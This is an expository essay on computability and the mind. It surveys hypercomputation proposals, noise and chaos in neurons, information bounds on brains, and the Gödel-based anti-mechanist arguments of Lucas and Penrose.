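Every version of the physical thesis is a conjecture, and mathematics alone can't prove it because it depends on the laws of physics. Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute but a well-tested theory could contradict. Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws nearly always turn computable starting conditions into computable results. This is the main evidence for the thesis. Deutsch adds that if current ideas about the thermodynamics of black holes are right, a region with a finite surface has only finitely many distinguishable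 states, so his quantum computer could simulate it perfectly. But he leaves the question open until physicists better understand the universe's possible states and how they change.

### A wave that starts out computable

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published an exception to the usual pattern, based on the wave equation, which describes sound and light. They specified a three-dimensional wave. A program can calculate the wave's initial height at every point, but no program can calculate its height a short time later.

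The construction relies on the fact that when a spherical wave converges on its centre, its height there depends on its initial steepness as well as its initial height. A ripple can be extremely low and still be steep if it is narrow enough. In a simplified version of the construction, the initial wave is a sum of infinitely many ripples, one for each program that halts. If program number n halts after s steps, its ripple has a height of 1/2ⁿ⁺ˢ and, at a distance of one unit from the centre, a slope of 1/2ⁿ.

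Running the first twenty programs for twenty steps each is enough to calculate the initial height to within a few millionths, because the other ripples are too low to matter. But the slopes at that distance add up to a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. One unit of time later, the height of the wave at the centre equals this number. A program that could calculate this height to any accuracy could solve the halting problem.

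Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in *Is Wave Propagation Computable or Can Wave Computers Beat the Turing Machine?* (2002). They proved that a program can calculate the later wave if it receives the slopes of the initial wave as well as its heights, each to whatever accuracy it needs. In the example above, no program can supply the slopes. The uncomputable number was therefore already present in the initial slopes, and the wave only converted it into a height. They also proved that the later wave is computable if the measure of how close two waves are takes account of their slopes, as a wave's energy does.

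There are also physical objections. The initial wave would need arbitrarily fine ripples, but sound cannot have ripples narrower than the gaps between molecules. Copeland and Shagrir quote the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, who doubted that such a complicated wave would arise naturally and pointed out that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. Any finite number of digits is computable, because some program prints them. Pitowsky still accepted that the example shows a law of physics need not preserve computability. Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether the initial conditions are physically possible.

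### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proposed a different kind of system, a network with a fixed number of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. If the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. But if the weights can be any real numbers, then for every infinite family of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem, there is a network that answers all of them correctly.

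Such a network looks up the answers in one of its weights, a number with infinitely many binary digits. The nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever. If the weight begins 0.011, program 1 runs forever and programs 2 and 3 halt. To find the third digit, the network doubles the weight three times, each time reading and removing the digit that moves in front of the point. Siegelmann and Sontag used a more careful encoding, but the principle is the same.

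The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that any uncomputability in these networks' output comes from their weights. If a program can generate the digits of every weight, a program can also compute the network's output. To build a network that solves the halting problem, an engineer would already need to know all the answers.

A defender might say that nature could supply the weight. Deutsch mentions an idea of Chaitin's that the first few digits of a single physical constant could contain the answers to all the "interesting" questions that a given formal system leaves undecided, and he sees nothing incoherent in it. Even if nobody could check the answers, he points out that people trust calculators because they accept the physical theory behind the design, not because they have checked every sum.

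So Davis's objection doesn't rule out a natural constant of this kind, but nobody has a theory that predicts one. A natural quantity could also be uncomputable without being useful. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but the digits of a typical one are like a record of coin tosses and don't encode the answers to any problem. Even a weight with the right digits would be very hard to use, because the network must hold it steady to about one part in 10³⁰ to read its hundredth binary digit, and any noise in the network limits how many digits it can read.

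### Waiting forever in a finite time

A simple procedure almost solves the halting problem. It starts with the answer "never halts", runs the program, and changes the answer to "halts" if the program stops. The final answer is always right, but while the program is still running, nobody knows whether the current answer is final. Machines that work this way are called trial-and-error machines. Syropoulos (2008), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, counts them as feasible devices that solve the halting problem and therefore as evidence against the Church–Turing thesis. But an answer that might still change doesn't help someone who needs to know whether to keep waiting.

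Syropoulos also defends a quantum proposal by the physicist Tien Kieu. Kieu would build a quantum system whose lowest-energy state reveals whether a given equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is the undecidable problem behind Tachikawa's theorem. He would start with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and gradually turn it into the one he wants. According to a theorem of quantum mechanics, the system will probably stay in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough.

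The difficulty is knowing how slowly the process must run. If a program could calculate a safe speed for every equation, an ordinary computer could probably simulate the process at that speed and solve the problem without a quantum system. Warren Smith published objections to Kieu's method, but Kieu rejects them.

Being able to run a computation forever and then look at the answer could help solve problems that no ordinary computer can. One imaginary machine does its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter, its third in an eighth, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. No known material could keep speeding up like this. But according to general relativity, two clocks can run at very different rates, and in some space-times, called Malament–Hogarth space-times, an observer reaches a moment by which another traveller's entire endless future has already happened.

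Copeland and Shagrir describe a version due to the mathematician István Németi and his collaborators. A computer on Earth runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts, while an observer falls into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The observer writes down "never halts" and changes this only if a signal arrives. For the observer, clocks on Earth run faster and faster without limit, so the computer's infinite run is over after a finite time. If no signal has arrived by then, the program never halts. Németi thinks that the observer could survive the fall and use the answer afterwards.

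This plan has several problems. The computer may need unlimited memory, and so an unlimited amount of matter or energy. John Earman and John Norton pointed out that the computer's signals would gain so much energy on the way in that they might destroy the observer. Németi's group has suggested ways around both problems.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, raise a further difficulty. A black hole slowly evaporates by giving off radiation, so it would not last for an infinite computation unless something kept feeding it. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature could sustain it, but would also expose the computer to that radiation. Over an infinite time, the computer would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it, even though this is very unlikely in any given year. Borsten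 and Kim apply the same reasoning to anti-de Sitter space, a simple theoretical space-time in which a computer could also seem to run forever within an observer's finite past.

For several kinds of space-time, they derive a maximum speed-up that depends on how much energy the observer and the computer can withstand. In flat space-time, the observer gains time by accelerating. By their formula, an observer who can withstand temperatures up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature, could gain a factor of up to about e^(10¹⁴) for every second of the observer's time. But any finite speed-up, however large, only lets the observer find out which programs halt within some finite number of steps. The longest-running programs that eventually halt take longer than any limit one can calculate in advance.

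Borsten and Kim's argument gives a good reason to doubt that an infinite computation could survive quantum effects, but it does not prove that such machines are impossible. It relies partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, some of which they use to exclude large black holes that can never evaporate. They also set aside observers who consist purely of information and could travel at the speed of light.

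### Randomness

Quantum mechanics seems to offer a much simpler uncomputable process. Suppose a physicist sends an endless series of photons, one at a time, at a half-silvered mirror. Each photon has an even chance of passing through, and the physicist writes 1 if it does and 0 if it bounces off.

The resulting sequence is almost certainly uncomputable. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all the programs in a numbered list, and each prints at most one endless sequence. The chance that the first k photon results match a particular sequence is 1/2ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. So the chance of matching any one program's output forever is zero, and the sum of these chances over the whole list is also zero.

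Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe has unlimited memory and genuine randomness. They note that whether any physical source could produce unlimited random digits is an open question. Svozil (2018) warns in *Undecidability everywhere?* that apparent quantum randomness might hide a deterministic mechanism. Copeland thinks a computer connected to a random source would refute the modest thesis too. Shagrir disagrees because he does not think such a machine computes the sequence it produces.

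Even if genuine randomness exists, it does not let a machine compute any new function, provided the probability of each random bit is a computable number, such as 1/2. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved this in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956).

To see why, suppose that a machine M tosses fair coins as it runs and that, for every number n, it has a two-thirds chance of printing the correct value of some function f(n). An ordinary program can then find f(n) without tossing any coins. It works out what M would do for every possible result of one toss, then of two tosses, then of three, and so on. Three tosses, for example, have eight possible results, each with a probability of 1/8. The program keeps a running total of the probability that M prints each answer, and it stops and prints the first answer whose total exceeds 1/2. The correct answer's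 total eventually exceeds 1/2, and no wrong answer's total can, because the wrong answers share a probability of at most one third.

The result also covers machines that rarely succeed. Suppose M has a one-in-a-million chance of printing a particular endless sequence. Then there is some finite series of opening tosses after which its chance of printing that sequence is more than 1/2. A program with those tosses built in could use the same method to calculate the whole sequence, so the sequence must be computable. M therefore has no chance of printing an uncomputable sequence specified in advance, such as the full list of answers to the halting problem, even though it is almost certain to print some uncomputable sequence if it just prints its coin tosses.

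The condition about probabilities is necessary. If a coin's chance of landing heads were an uncomputable number, one could toss it many times and use the proportion of heads to estimate more and more of the number's digits. With a suitable coin, one could get the answers to the halting problem this way, as with Siegelmann and Sontag's weight. Deutsch notes that his quantum computer can produce a bit with any probability, including uncomputable ones, and that an ordinary computer with a random source can only come arbitrarily close. But to choose the right probability deliberately, someone would already need the answers to the halting problem.

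So a process can be unpredictable and still be simulated by a computer with a random source. Nobody can predict whether the next photon will pass through the mirror, but a laptop connected to a second mirror can produce results with exactly the same odds, and no statistical test could tell the two sequences apart. Likewise, if a person's decisions depended partly on quantum events in neurons, and the odds of each decision were computable, a program with a random source could make decisions with the same odds. The program would not always choose what the person chose, but if chance really played a part, the person might also choose differently in a repeat of the same moment.

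### Is step 2 true?

No experiment has revealed an uncomputable process, except possibly a random one. Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, but they thought it premature to assert the thesis.

Even if an uncomputable process existed, it would be hard to recognise. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes recent discussion of whether anyone could ever confirm that a system can do something uncomputable. For example, suppose physicists found a device that seemed to solve the halting problem. However many answers it gave, some ordinary program could print the same finite list. If the device wrongly indicated that a program never halts, an ordinary computer could eventually expose the mistake by running that program until it stopped. But no computer could confirm every correct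 "never halts" answer by running programs.

Deutsch answers that the evidence would have to come from a theory. If a theory implied that the device worked and had made many other successful predictions from the same principles, physicists would have reason to believe it. No such theory exists, though Penrose hopes that quantum gravity will supply one.

The argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain obeys the laws of physics also relies on a conjecture, but that conjecture has better support. The known laws of physics give computable results, or computable odds, in every realistic case that anyone has worked out. Each proposal for an uncomputable process needs something nobody has observed, such as a weight with infinitely many usable digits or a computer that survives forever. It is therefore reasonable to think that step 2 is probably false, at least if "uncomputable"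 means more than random, but nobody has proved it false.

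## Does describing a brain take infinite precision?

Another objection to computer models of the brain is that a digital description would always leave something out, even if every law of physics were computable. The voltage across a neuron's membrane and the concentration of calcium inside the cell seem to vary smoothly, so an exact value could have infinitely many digits, and a computer can store only finitely many. The missing digits might affect what the brain does.

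If this is right, no finite string of symbols can record a brain's exact state. To conclude that this limits AI, one would also have to show that some human capacity depends on the digits a finite description leaves out.

### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) accepted the premise of this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine" (one that jumps between separate states), and that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may greatly change the impulse that leaves it. But he denied that this would matter in his imitation game, in which an interrogator asks typed questions and tries to tell a machine from a person.

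Turing's example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. If an interrogator asks the analyser for π, a digital computer cannot predict exactly what it will type, but the computer can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. He thought the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

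The reply works only if the analyser's deviations from π are errors. If they carried a message, a computer that chose its digits at random would lose the message. So for a brain, the reply depends on whether the fine detail of a neuron's voltage carries information or is just noise.

### Noise in neurons

Neurons communicate with spikes, brief pulses of voltage that travel along a fibre called an axon. The voltage changes when charged atoms flow through ion channels, which are proteins with a pore. As *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels to neuronal noise* explains, each channel is always in one of several separate shapes, some open and some closed, and heat makes it switch between them at random. A voltage that looks smooth therefore results partly from many channels opening and closing at random.

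Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, used theory and simulations to estimate the effect of noise in axons less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In C-fibres, one type of these axons, a spike's height can vary by up to 20 millivolts and its width by up to half a millisecond as it travels along the axon.

Synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are noisier still. When a spike arrives, a synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or nothing. At synapses between large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex, a spike triggers a release about 50% of the time in slices of tissue and an estimated 10% of the time in a living brain, according to Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks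 this kind of synaptic noise as the largest source of unpredictability in such neurons, with ion channels second. Channel noise is still considerable, accounting for about half the precision that spikes lost when experimenters added background noise in *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*.

Noise limits how many digits of a voltage can matter. Suppose a signal ranges over 100 millivolts and noise typically shifts it by 1 millivolt. Describing the signal in steps of 0.001 millivolts takes 100,000 levels, which fit in 17 bits, and the rounding errors are far smaller than the noise.

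Some neuroscientists think that part of this apparent noise is signal. *Neural Code* describes the dispute, in which one side suspects that the variability comes from things experimenters fail to control, such as attention. If so, neurons are more precise than they look. But a hidden signal would have to pass through the same channels and synapses, so its precision would be finite.

### What noise does to an analogue computer

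A network whose weights have infinitely many usable digits could solve the halting problem if nothing disturbed it. In the late 1990s, two theorems showed how much of this power remains with noise. They compare noisy networks to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. A two-state automaton can determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s by changing state at every 1. No finite automaton can determine, for strings of every length, whether there are as many 0s as 1s, because it would have to keep an unlimited count.

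Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, considered any system whose state is a fixed-length list of bounded numbers, such as the outputs of a network's units. At each step the system reads a symbol and moves to a new state, which noise then shifts at random. It must answer a yes-or-no question about each string of symbols correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They proved that, under a mild assumption about the smoothness of the noise, such a system can answer only questions that a finite automaton can answer. This is true however small the noise is, even if the system has unlimited time and its weights are arbitrary real numbers.

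Noise turns each exact state into a probability distribution over possible states. Two states that differ only in digits far past the decimal point produce almost the same distribution, so the system is almost equally likely to accept an input from either. Only finitely many distributions differ enough to change that likelihood noticeably, so a finite automaton can keep track of them.

The theorem also applies to networks of spiking neurons. Maass and Orponen divide time into windows of, for example, 30 milliseconds, and define the network's state as the exact times each neuron fired during a window. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends the result to a wider class of noisy machines. Limiting precision has the same effect even without noise, according to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021).

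Some kinds of noise make a neural network less powerful than a finite automaton. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied noise that follows a bell curve, so that large disturbances are rare but always possible. They proved that for every network with this noise there is a number r such that the network's answer for any string longer than r symbols depends only on the last r. The network therefore cannot recognise which strings begin with 0, which a finite automaton can do.

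In the proof, each step has a probability of at least c of putting the network into a state that doesn't depend on the previous one. If c is 1%, then after a thousand steps the first symbol can change the probability of any answer by at most about 1 in 23,000.

People can remember how a sentence began, which is consistent with the theorem because r is more than the number of steps in a lifetime if c is small enough. A laptop also has limited memory and some noise, so it faces the same limits in the very long run. The theorems imply that a noisy brain cannot use the infinitely many digits of a continuous quantity to do what no computer can, but they do not imply that brains are simple or forgetful.

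### Chaos

Small differences could still matter if the brain amplified them. The earlier rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, does this. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. Someone who knows only the first 50 binary digits can therefore predict which half of the interval the number will be in for 50 steps, counting the present one, but no further. Predicting 100 steps takes 100 digits. Systems that amplify small differences in this way are called chaotic.

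A chaotic rule can still be computable, because predicting its behavior over any finite time takes only finitely many digits. But a simulation that starts from a rounded record will soon diverge from the original.

Nolte and colleagues measured how soon two runs of a simulated piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, would diverge. They saved the simulation's complete state and resumed it twice, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. The researchers then switched off the noise and added one extra spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, and they did so even after a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

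If real brains are like this, no simulation will track one person's exact brain activity for even a second. But the brain itself wouldn't repeat that activity either if someone could restart it from the same state, because the noise would be different.

A reliable ability must persist despite this divergence. Someone who can multiply seven by eight gets 56 on different days, with different noise each time, so the ability cannot depend on one exact sequence of voltages. Nolte and colleagues saw a simple version of this reliability in simulated neurons. When signals arrived from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, the neurons briefly fired at times that were repeatable to within milliseconds, despite the chaos.

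To reproduce a capacity, a program only needs to reproduce typical behaviour, giving the right kinds of response with the right frequencies. Climate scientists similarly estimate how many wet days London has in an average April without predicting whether it will rain on the 14th. An exact simulation would matter for predicting what a particular person will decide next Tuesday, but an AI could surpass people without being able to predict them.

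This evidence comes from a computer model of rat tissue. The model shows that chaos and reliable responses can coexist, but it cannot show whether real brains also contain an uncomputable process, because it includes only what its programmers put in.

### How many states can a brain have?

Physics may also limit the number of digits directly. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the information that a system of a given size and energy can contain. In bits, the limit is

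2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes that of the system's mass, mc², which for a brain is almost all of it. With mass in kilograms and radius in metres, the limit is then about 2.58 × 10⁴³ × mR.

A human brain has a mass of about 1.5 kg and, if moulded into a ball, would have a radius of 6.7 cm. The limit is therefore 2.58 × 10⁴³ × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. As a check, *Genesis*, a paper on cosmology, gives a figure of about 4 × 10⁶ bits for a hydrogen atom. The brain's mass times its radius is about 6 × 10³⁵ times the atom's, which gives 2.4 × 10⁴² bits, the same result apart from rounding.

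With that many bits, the number of distinguishable states has about 8 × 10⁴¹ digits. That number is finite, but the limit is very loose. According to work by Schiffer and Bekenstein cited in *Genesis*, the formula probably overestimates the true maximum by a factor of at least 100. Textbook figures put the thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kg of water at body temperature at only about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. Estimates of how much a brain can store are far smaller still. Turing mentioned a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower end.

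"Distinguishable" here means that some measurement could tell the states apart with certainty. Quantum mechanics also allows superpositions of these states, whose proportions vary continuously. A finite description can round these proportions, because they only affect the odds of what happens, and rounding them slightly changes the odds slightly. The overlap between two states of an isolated system stays constant under the equations of quantum mechanics, so a small rounding error in the initial state does not grow as it does in classical chaos.

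The bound assumes a complete system whose own gravity is weak, as Bekenstein (2005) explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*. It also faces the "species problem", which *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound* describes. If nature had enough kinds of light particle, a box with a fixed energy could have more states than the formula allows, though nobody has evidence that nature has so many. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, avoids this problem with a more exact version of the bound, which compares a region with the same region when it is empty and follows from existing quantum theory.

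A brain's gravity is weak, but a brain is not a complete system. It takes in oxygen and glucose, gives off heat, and constantly receives signals from the body. Even an exact record of a brain would not be enough to predict what it does next, because that also depends on what reaches it from outside.

One response is to draw a larger boundary. For a person in a sealed spherical room with a radius of 3 metres and 200 kg of contents, the limit is about 1.5 × 10⁴⁶ bits, which is still finite. Another response is to treat whatever crosses the boundary as input that a generating rule can take into account. Even if the surroundings supplied something no program could generate, this would not obviously favour brains, because a computer can have sensors too.

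### A lookup table for a lifetime

If a brain has finitely many distinguishable states, only finitely many different inputs can make a distinguishable difference to it at any moment. An 80-year life divides into about 2.5 × 10¹² milliseconds, so there are finitely many possible sequences of inputs over that time. A table could list every sequence up to that length, with the person's next action after each. If chance plays a part, the table would give the odds of each possible action, rounded to a hundred decimal places.

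This table is finite, so a program could contain it. The program would look up each sequence of inputs as it arrived, use a random source where necessary, and produce each response with a probability so close to the person's that no experiment could detect the difference. A person's behaviour over a lifetime is therefore computable in the strict sense.

Nobody could build such a table. Suppose it covers only typed conversation, on a keyboard with 100 keys, at one keystroke per second. After one minute there are 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible sequences. Kiefer cites an estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, so a table for one minute of typing would fill it even if each entry took up a single bit. Someone would also have to find out what the person would do in each case.

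The argument also gives no reason to think that the brain follows computable laws, or that a program of reasonable size could match it. The same argument would work even for a brain that contained a device for solving the halting problem, because the device could give only finitely many answers in a lifetime.

Nobody can therefore prove that people have an uncomputable capacity just by pointing to something a person has done. Lucas and Penrose need an idealised mathematician who could keep answering questions forever. Someone arguing about real people has to claim that no program small enough to run could do as well, which is a claim about size and speed rather than computability.

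### Do physical quantities have infinitely many digits?

Most physicists use real numbers for positions and voltages without worrying about their infinitely many digits. Nicolas Gisin, a physicist at the University of Geneva, thinks these digits do not exist. In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018), he assumes that every bit of information takes up some space. A cubic centimetre containing a marble can then hold only finitely many bits, but a typical real number contains infinitely many. He concludes that the marble's centre has no position that three real numbers could specify exactly.

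Gisin applies the doubling rule to weather, where a number in the left half of the interval means rain and one in the right half means sun. The weather a billion steps from now then depends on roughly the billionth digit of today's number. On the usual view, that digit already exists, so the weather is settled. Gisin thinks the digit has no value yet and will get one later by chance. His version of classical mechanics keeps the usual equations and makes the same testable predictions, but in it the future is not yet settled.

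He later worked out the idea with Flavio Del Santo. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) explains how they replace each binary digit with a propensity, a number for how strongly the digit tends towards 1. A digit is completely undetermined when its propensity is 1/2 and becomes definite when its propensity reaches 0 or 1.

*Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020) responds by distinguishing a thing from its representation, which seems to be the weak point in Gisin's argument. The marble could have an exact position even if no written record of that position would fit inside a cubic centimetre, just as a road can have a length that nobody has written on it. Gisin allows that one may prefer to postulate that real numbers have physical significance.

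In *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond*, Gisin (2026) also says he does not know when a quantity becomes definite. He suggests that nature can create only a limited number of new bits per second in each cubic metre, but calls this a vague sketch and not yet a model.

If Gisin is right, a finite record of a brain can be exact at any moment, but no rule can determine everything the brain will do next. On the usual view, the distant digits of the brain's physical quantities exist, but nobody can ever read them. The difference matters little for simulation, because a finite description of a chaotic system needs new random bits as time passes, and supplying them is equivalent in practice to starting from a real number whose remaining digits are random (Gisin 2020, *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics*).

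## Does human mathematical insight exceed every formal system?

Lucas and Penrose base their argument against mechanism on what mathematicians can do with Gödel's theorems, not on measurements of the brain. Gödel had considered this argument in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society and drew a weaker conclusion. He believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorems could prove it. He thought they proved that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

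This disjunction is about an idealised mathematician, because some program could print the finitely many proofs that a real one writes down. Boyer made this point against Lucas in 1983, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, not what the person does before dying.

### Gödel's disjunction

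The disjunction relates three sets of arithmetical sentences, which *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* labels F, K and T:

- F contains the sentences that a particular formal system proves.
- K contains the sentences that the idealised mathematician could prove by any means, including axioms that nobody has thought of yet.
- T contains the true sentences.

Gödel assumed that K contains only truths. Suppose that mechanism is true, so that K equals F for some formal system. This system must then be sound. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence that the system doesn't prove. The system doesn't refute it either, since a sound system never proves a falsehood. Because K equals F, the idealised mathematician can neither prove nor refute the sentence. Logicians call such a sentence absolutely undecidable.

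So if mechanism is true, there are absolutely undecidable sentences. Gödel's disjunction is this claim written as "either mechanism is false or there are absolutely undecidable sentences", where both parts could be true.

A Gödel sentence that one system cannot prove need not be absolutely undecidable, since a stronger system can prove it. For example, a system that adds axioms about sets of whole numbers to Peano arithmetic can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel believed that people could in principle settle every mathematical question by finding new axioms. If he was right, the disjunction implies that mechanism is false.

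Gödel thought that both alternatives count against materialism. If mechanism is false, he argued, the mind cannot be reduced to the brain, which seems to be a machine with finitely many parts. (Penrose instead accepts that the mind is in the brain but denies that the brain is that kind of machine.) If there are absolutely undecidable sentences, Gödel argued, people did not create mathematics, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. This second argument is weak, because Conway created the Game of Life without knowing which patterns would eventually settle down.

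Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, denies this because he doesn't think K is a well-defined set. Mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. From the ancient Greeks to Gauss, almost all mathematicians rejected reasoning about completed infinite collections, which most now accept. Avron does accept a purely mathematical version of the disjunction, that any set of arithmetical sentences differs either from T or from the theorems of every formal system. Since this holds for every such set, we can't learn anything about humans in particular from it.

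Avron is right that Gödel's proof applies to people only if there is a definite set K of statements that an idealised person could prove. But this objection doesn't help Lucas or Penrose, because their arguments need that set too.

### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas claimed to prove outright that mechanism is false. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine has finitely many states and instructions, so the arithmetical sentences it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
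2. If the machine is equivalent to a human mind, S must be consistent and include basic arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine therefore cannot produce the Gödel sentence of S.
4. A human who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the machine is not equivalent to a human mind, and the same reasoning applies to every other machine.

Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine as an axiom would only produce a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas claims only that people are better than any given machine in one respect, not that they are better at mathematics overall.

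The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to arguments of this kind before Lucas published his. A human who follows Gödel's proof learns only that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and S proves this too. To see that the sentence is true, the human must also know that S is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not show.

People do seem to know that some systems are consistent. Few mathematicians doubt the axioms of Peano arithmetic, for example, because they are so clearly true of the whole numbers. But a machine that lists the theorems of standard set theory also proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So this example shows that people can do more than a machine that uses only Peano arithmetic, but not more than every machine.

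Nobody knows whether certain other systems are consistent. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain search never succeeds. If the hypothesis is false, the search eventually succeeds and Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, so the new system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Determining whether this system is consistent is therefore exactly as hard as settling the Riemann hypothesis.

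Lucas might reply that an idealised mathematician could determine whether each formal system is consistent. But someone who could do that for every system could also determine, for every search, whether it ever succeeds, and no program can do this. If Lucas starts by assuming that humans have this ability, he assumes his conclusion.

### Lucas's reply to Putnam

Lucas answered that his argument belongs to a debate in which a mechanist proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind and Lucas refutes that proposal. The mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine would not be a serious candidate. If the mechanist won't, Lucas asks whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it would not, it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. The machine's Gödel sentence is therefore true.

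Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, points out that the mechanist may be unable to answer either question. No program can list all and only the consistent machines, so if Lucas requires mechanists to recognise every consistent machine, he credits them with an ability that no machine has. A machine could also play Lucas's part in the debate, because writing down a Gödel sentence from a program's text and drawing the right conclusion from the mechanist's answer are both routine calculations.

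Krajewski strengthens this objection with a theorem. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical method for answering mechanists. It takes the text of any program and, if the program's arithmetical output is consistent, returns a sentence that the program never prints. The sentence need not be true. One could then write a program M that applies the method to all programs, including M itself, and prints every answer. M would work on the programs in rotation so that it never got stuck on one.

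If M's output were consistent, the method, applied to M, would return a sentence that M never prints. But M prints every sentence the method returns. M's output must therefore be inconsistent, so anyone who accepted all of the method's answers would contradict themselves. The method's mistakes come from inconsistent programs, whose Gödel sentences are false. No mechanical test can reliably filter these programs out.

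Lucas could avoid this result by denying that his method is mechanical. He says that part of what people learn from Gödel is a style of arguing that nobody can specify completely, and so nobody can program. This may be true, but then his argument assumes that human thought is not mechanical instead of deriving it from Gödel's theorem. Krajewski doesn't claim that his own theorem proves mechanism.

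Mechanists have also tried to program the repeated addition of Gödel sentences. A program can add the Gödel sentence of S to S, then add the Gödel sentence of the larger system, and so on without end. It can then start again from the system that contains all these additions. Mathematicians label the stages with ordinals, numbers that continue past 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing in 1939 and Feferman in 1962 showed that if a search never succeeds, this fact can be proved at some stage, but the result depends on how one describes the ordinals. No program can generate descriptions of all the ordinals needed. A supporter of Lucas might say that human insight can do this, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that every person will also reach a stage at which they cannot continue. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro concludes that these results support neither side.

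### A machine that cannot identify itself

Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, argued in 1967 that Lucas had overlooked the possibility that the human mind might be equivalent to a consistent machine whose program humans cannot identify. We could then see that the Gödel sentences of many systems are true, but we could not see this for the system equivalent to our own mind.

Krajewski illustrates this with an imaginary robot called Luke. People send simple robots to the Moon, where they build copies of themselves with small random changes. After many generations, natural selection happens to produce Luke, whose mathematical abilities exactly equal those of Lucas. Nobody designed Luke's program, and nobody can understand it. Luke might tell Lucas that no human mind could equal Luke's, using the same argument that Lucas makes about machines.

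Constructing a program's Gödel sentence is easy given the program's text. The difficulty is finding out that the program is equivalent to a human mind and that its output is consistent, and even a team of mathematicians with computers may not be able to do either. Lucas's reply addressed only the construction. He said that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence of even a very complicated system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents the difficulty as one of constructing the sentence.

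### Fallible machines

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing answered such arguments differently. He said the theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, but intelligent people make them, and an intelligent machine might too. If a machine's output includes a contradiction, Gödel's theorem does not imply that there is any sentence the machine cannot produce. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to feel very superior when a machine gives one, and that someone who beats one machine on one question has not beaten all machines at once.

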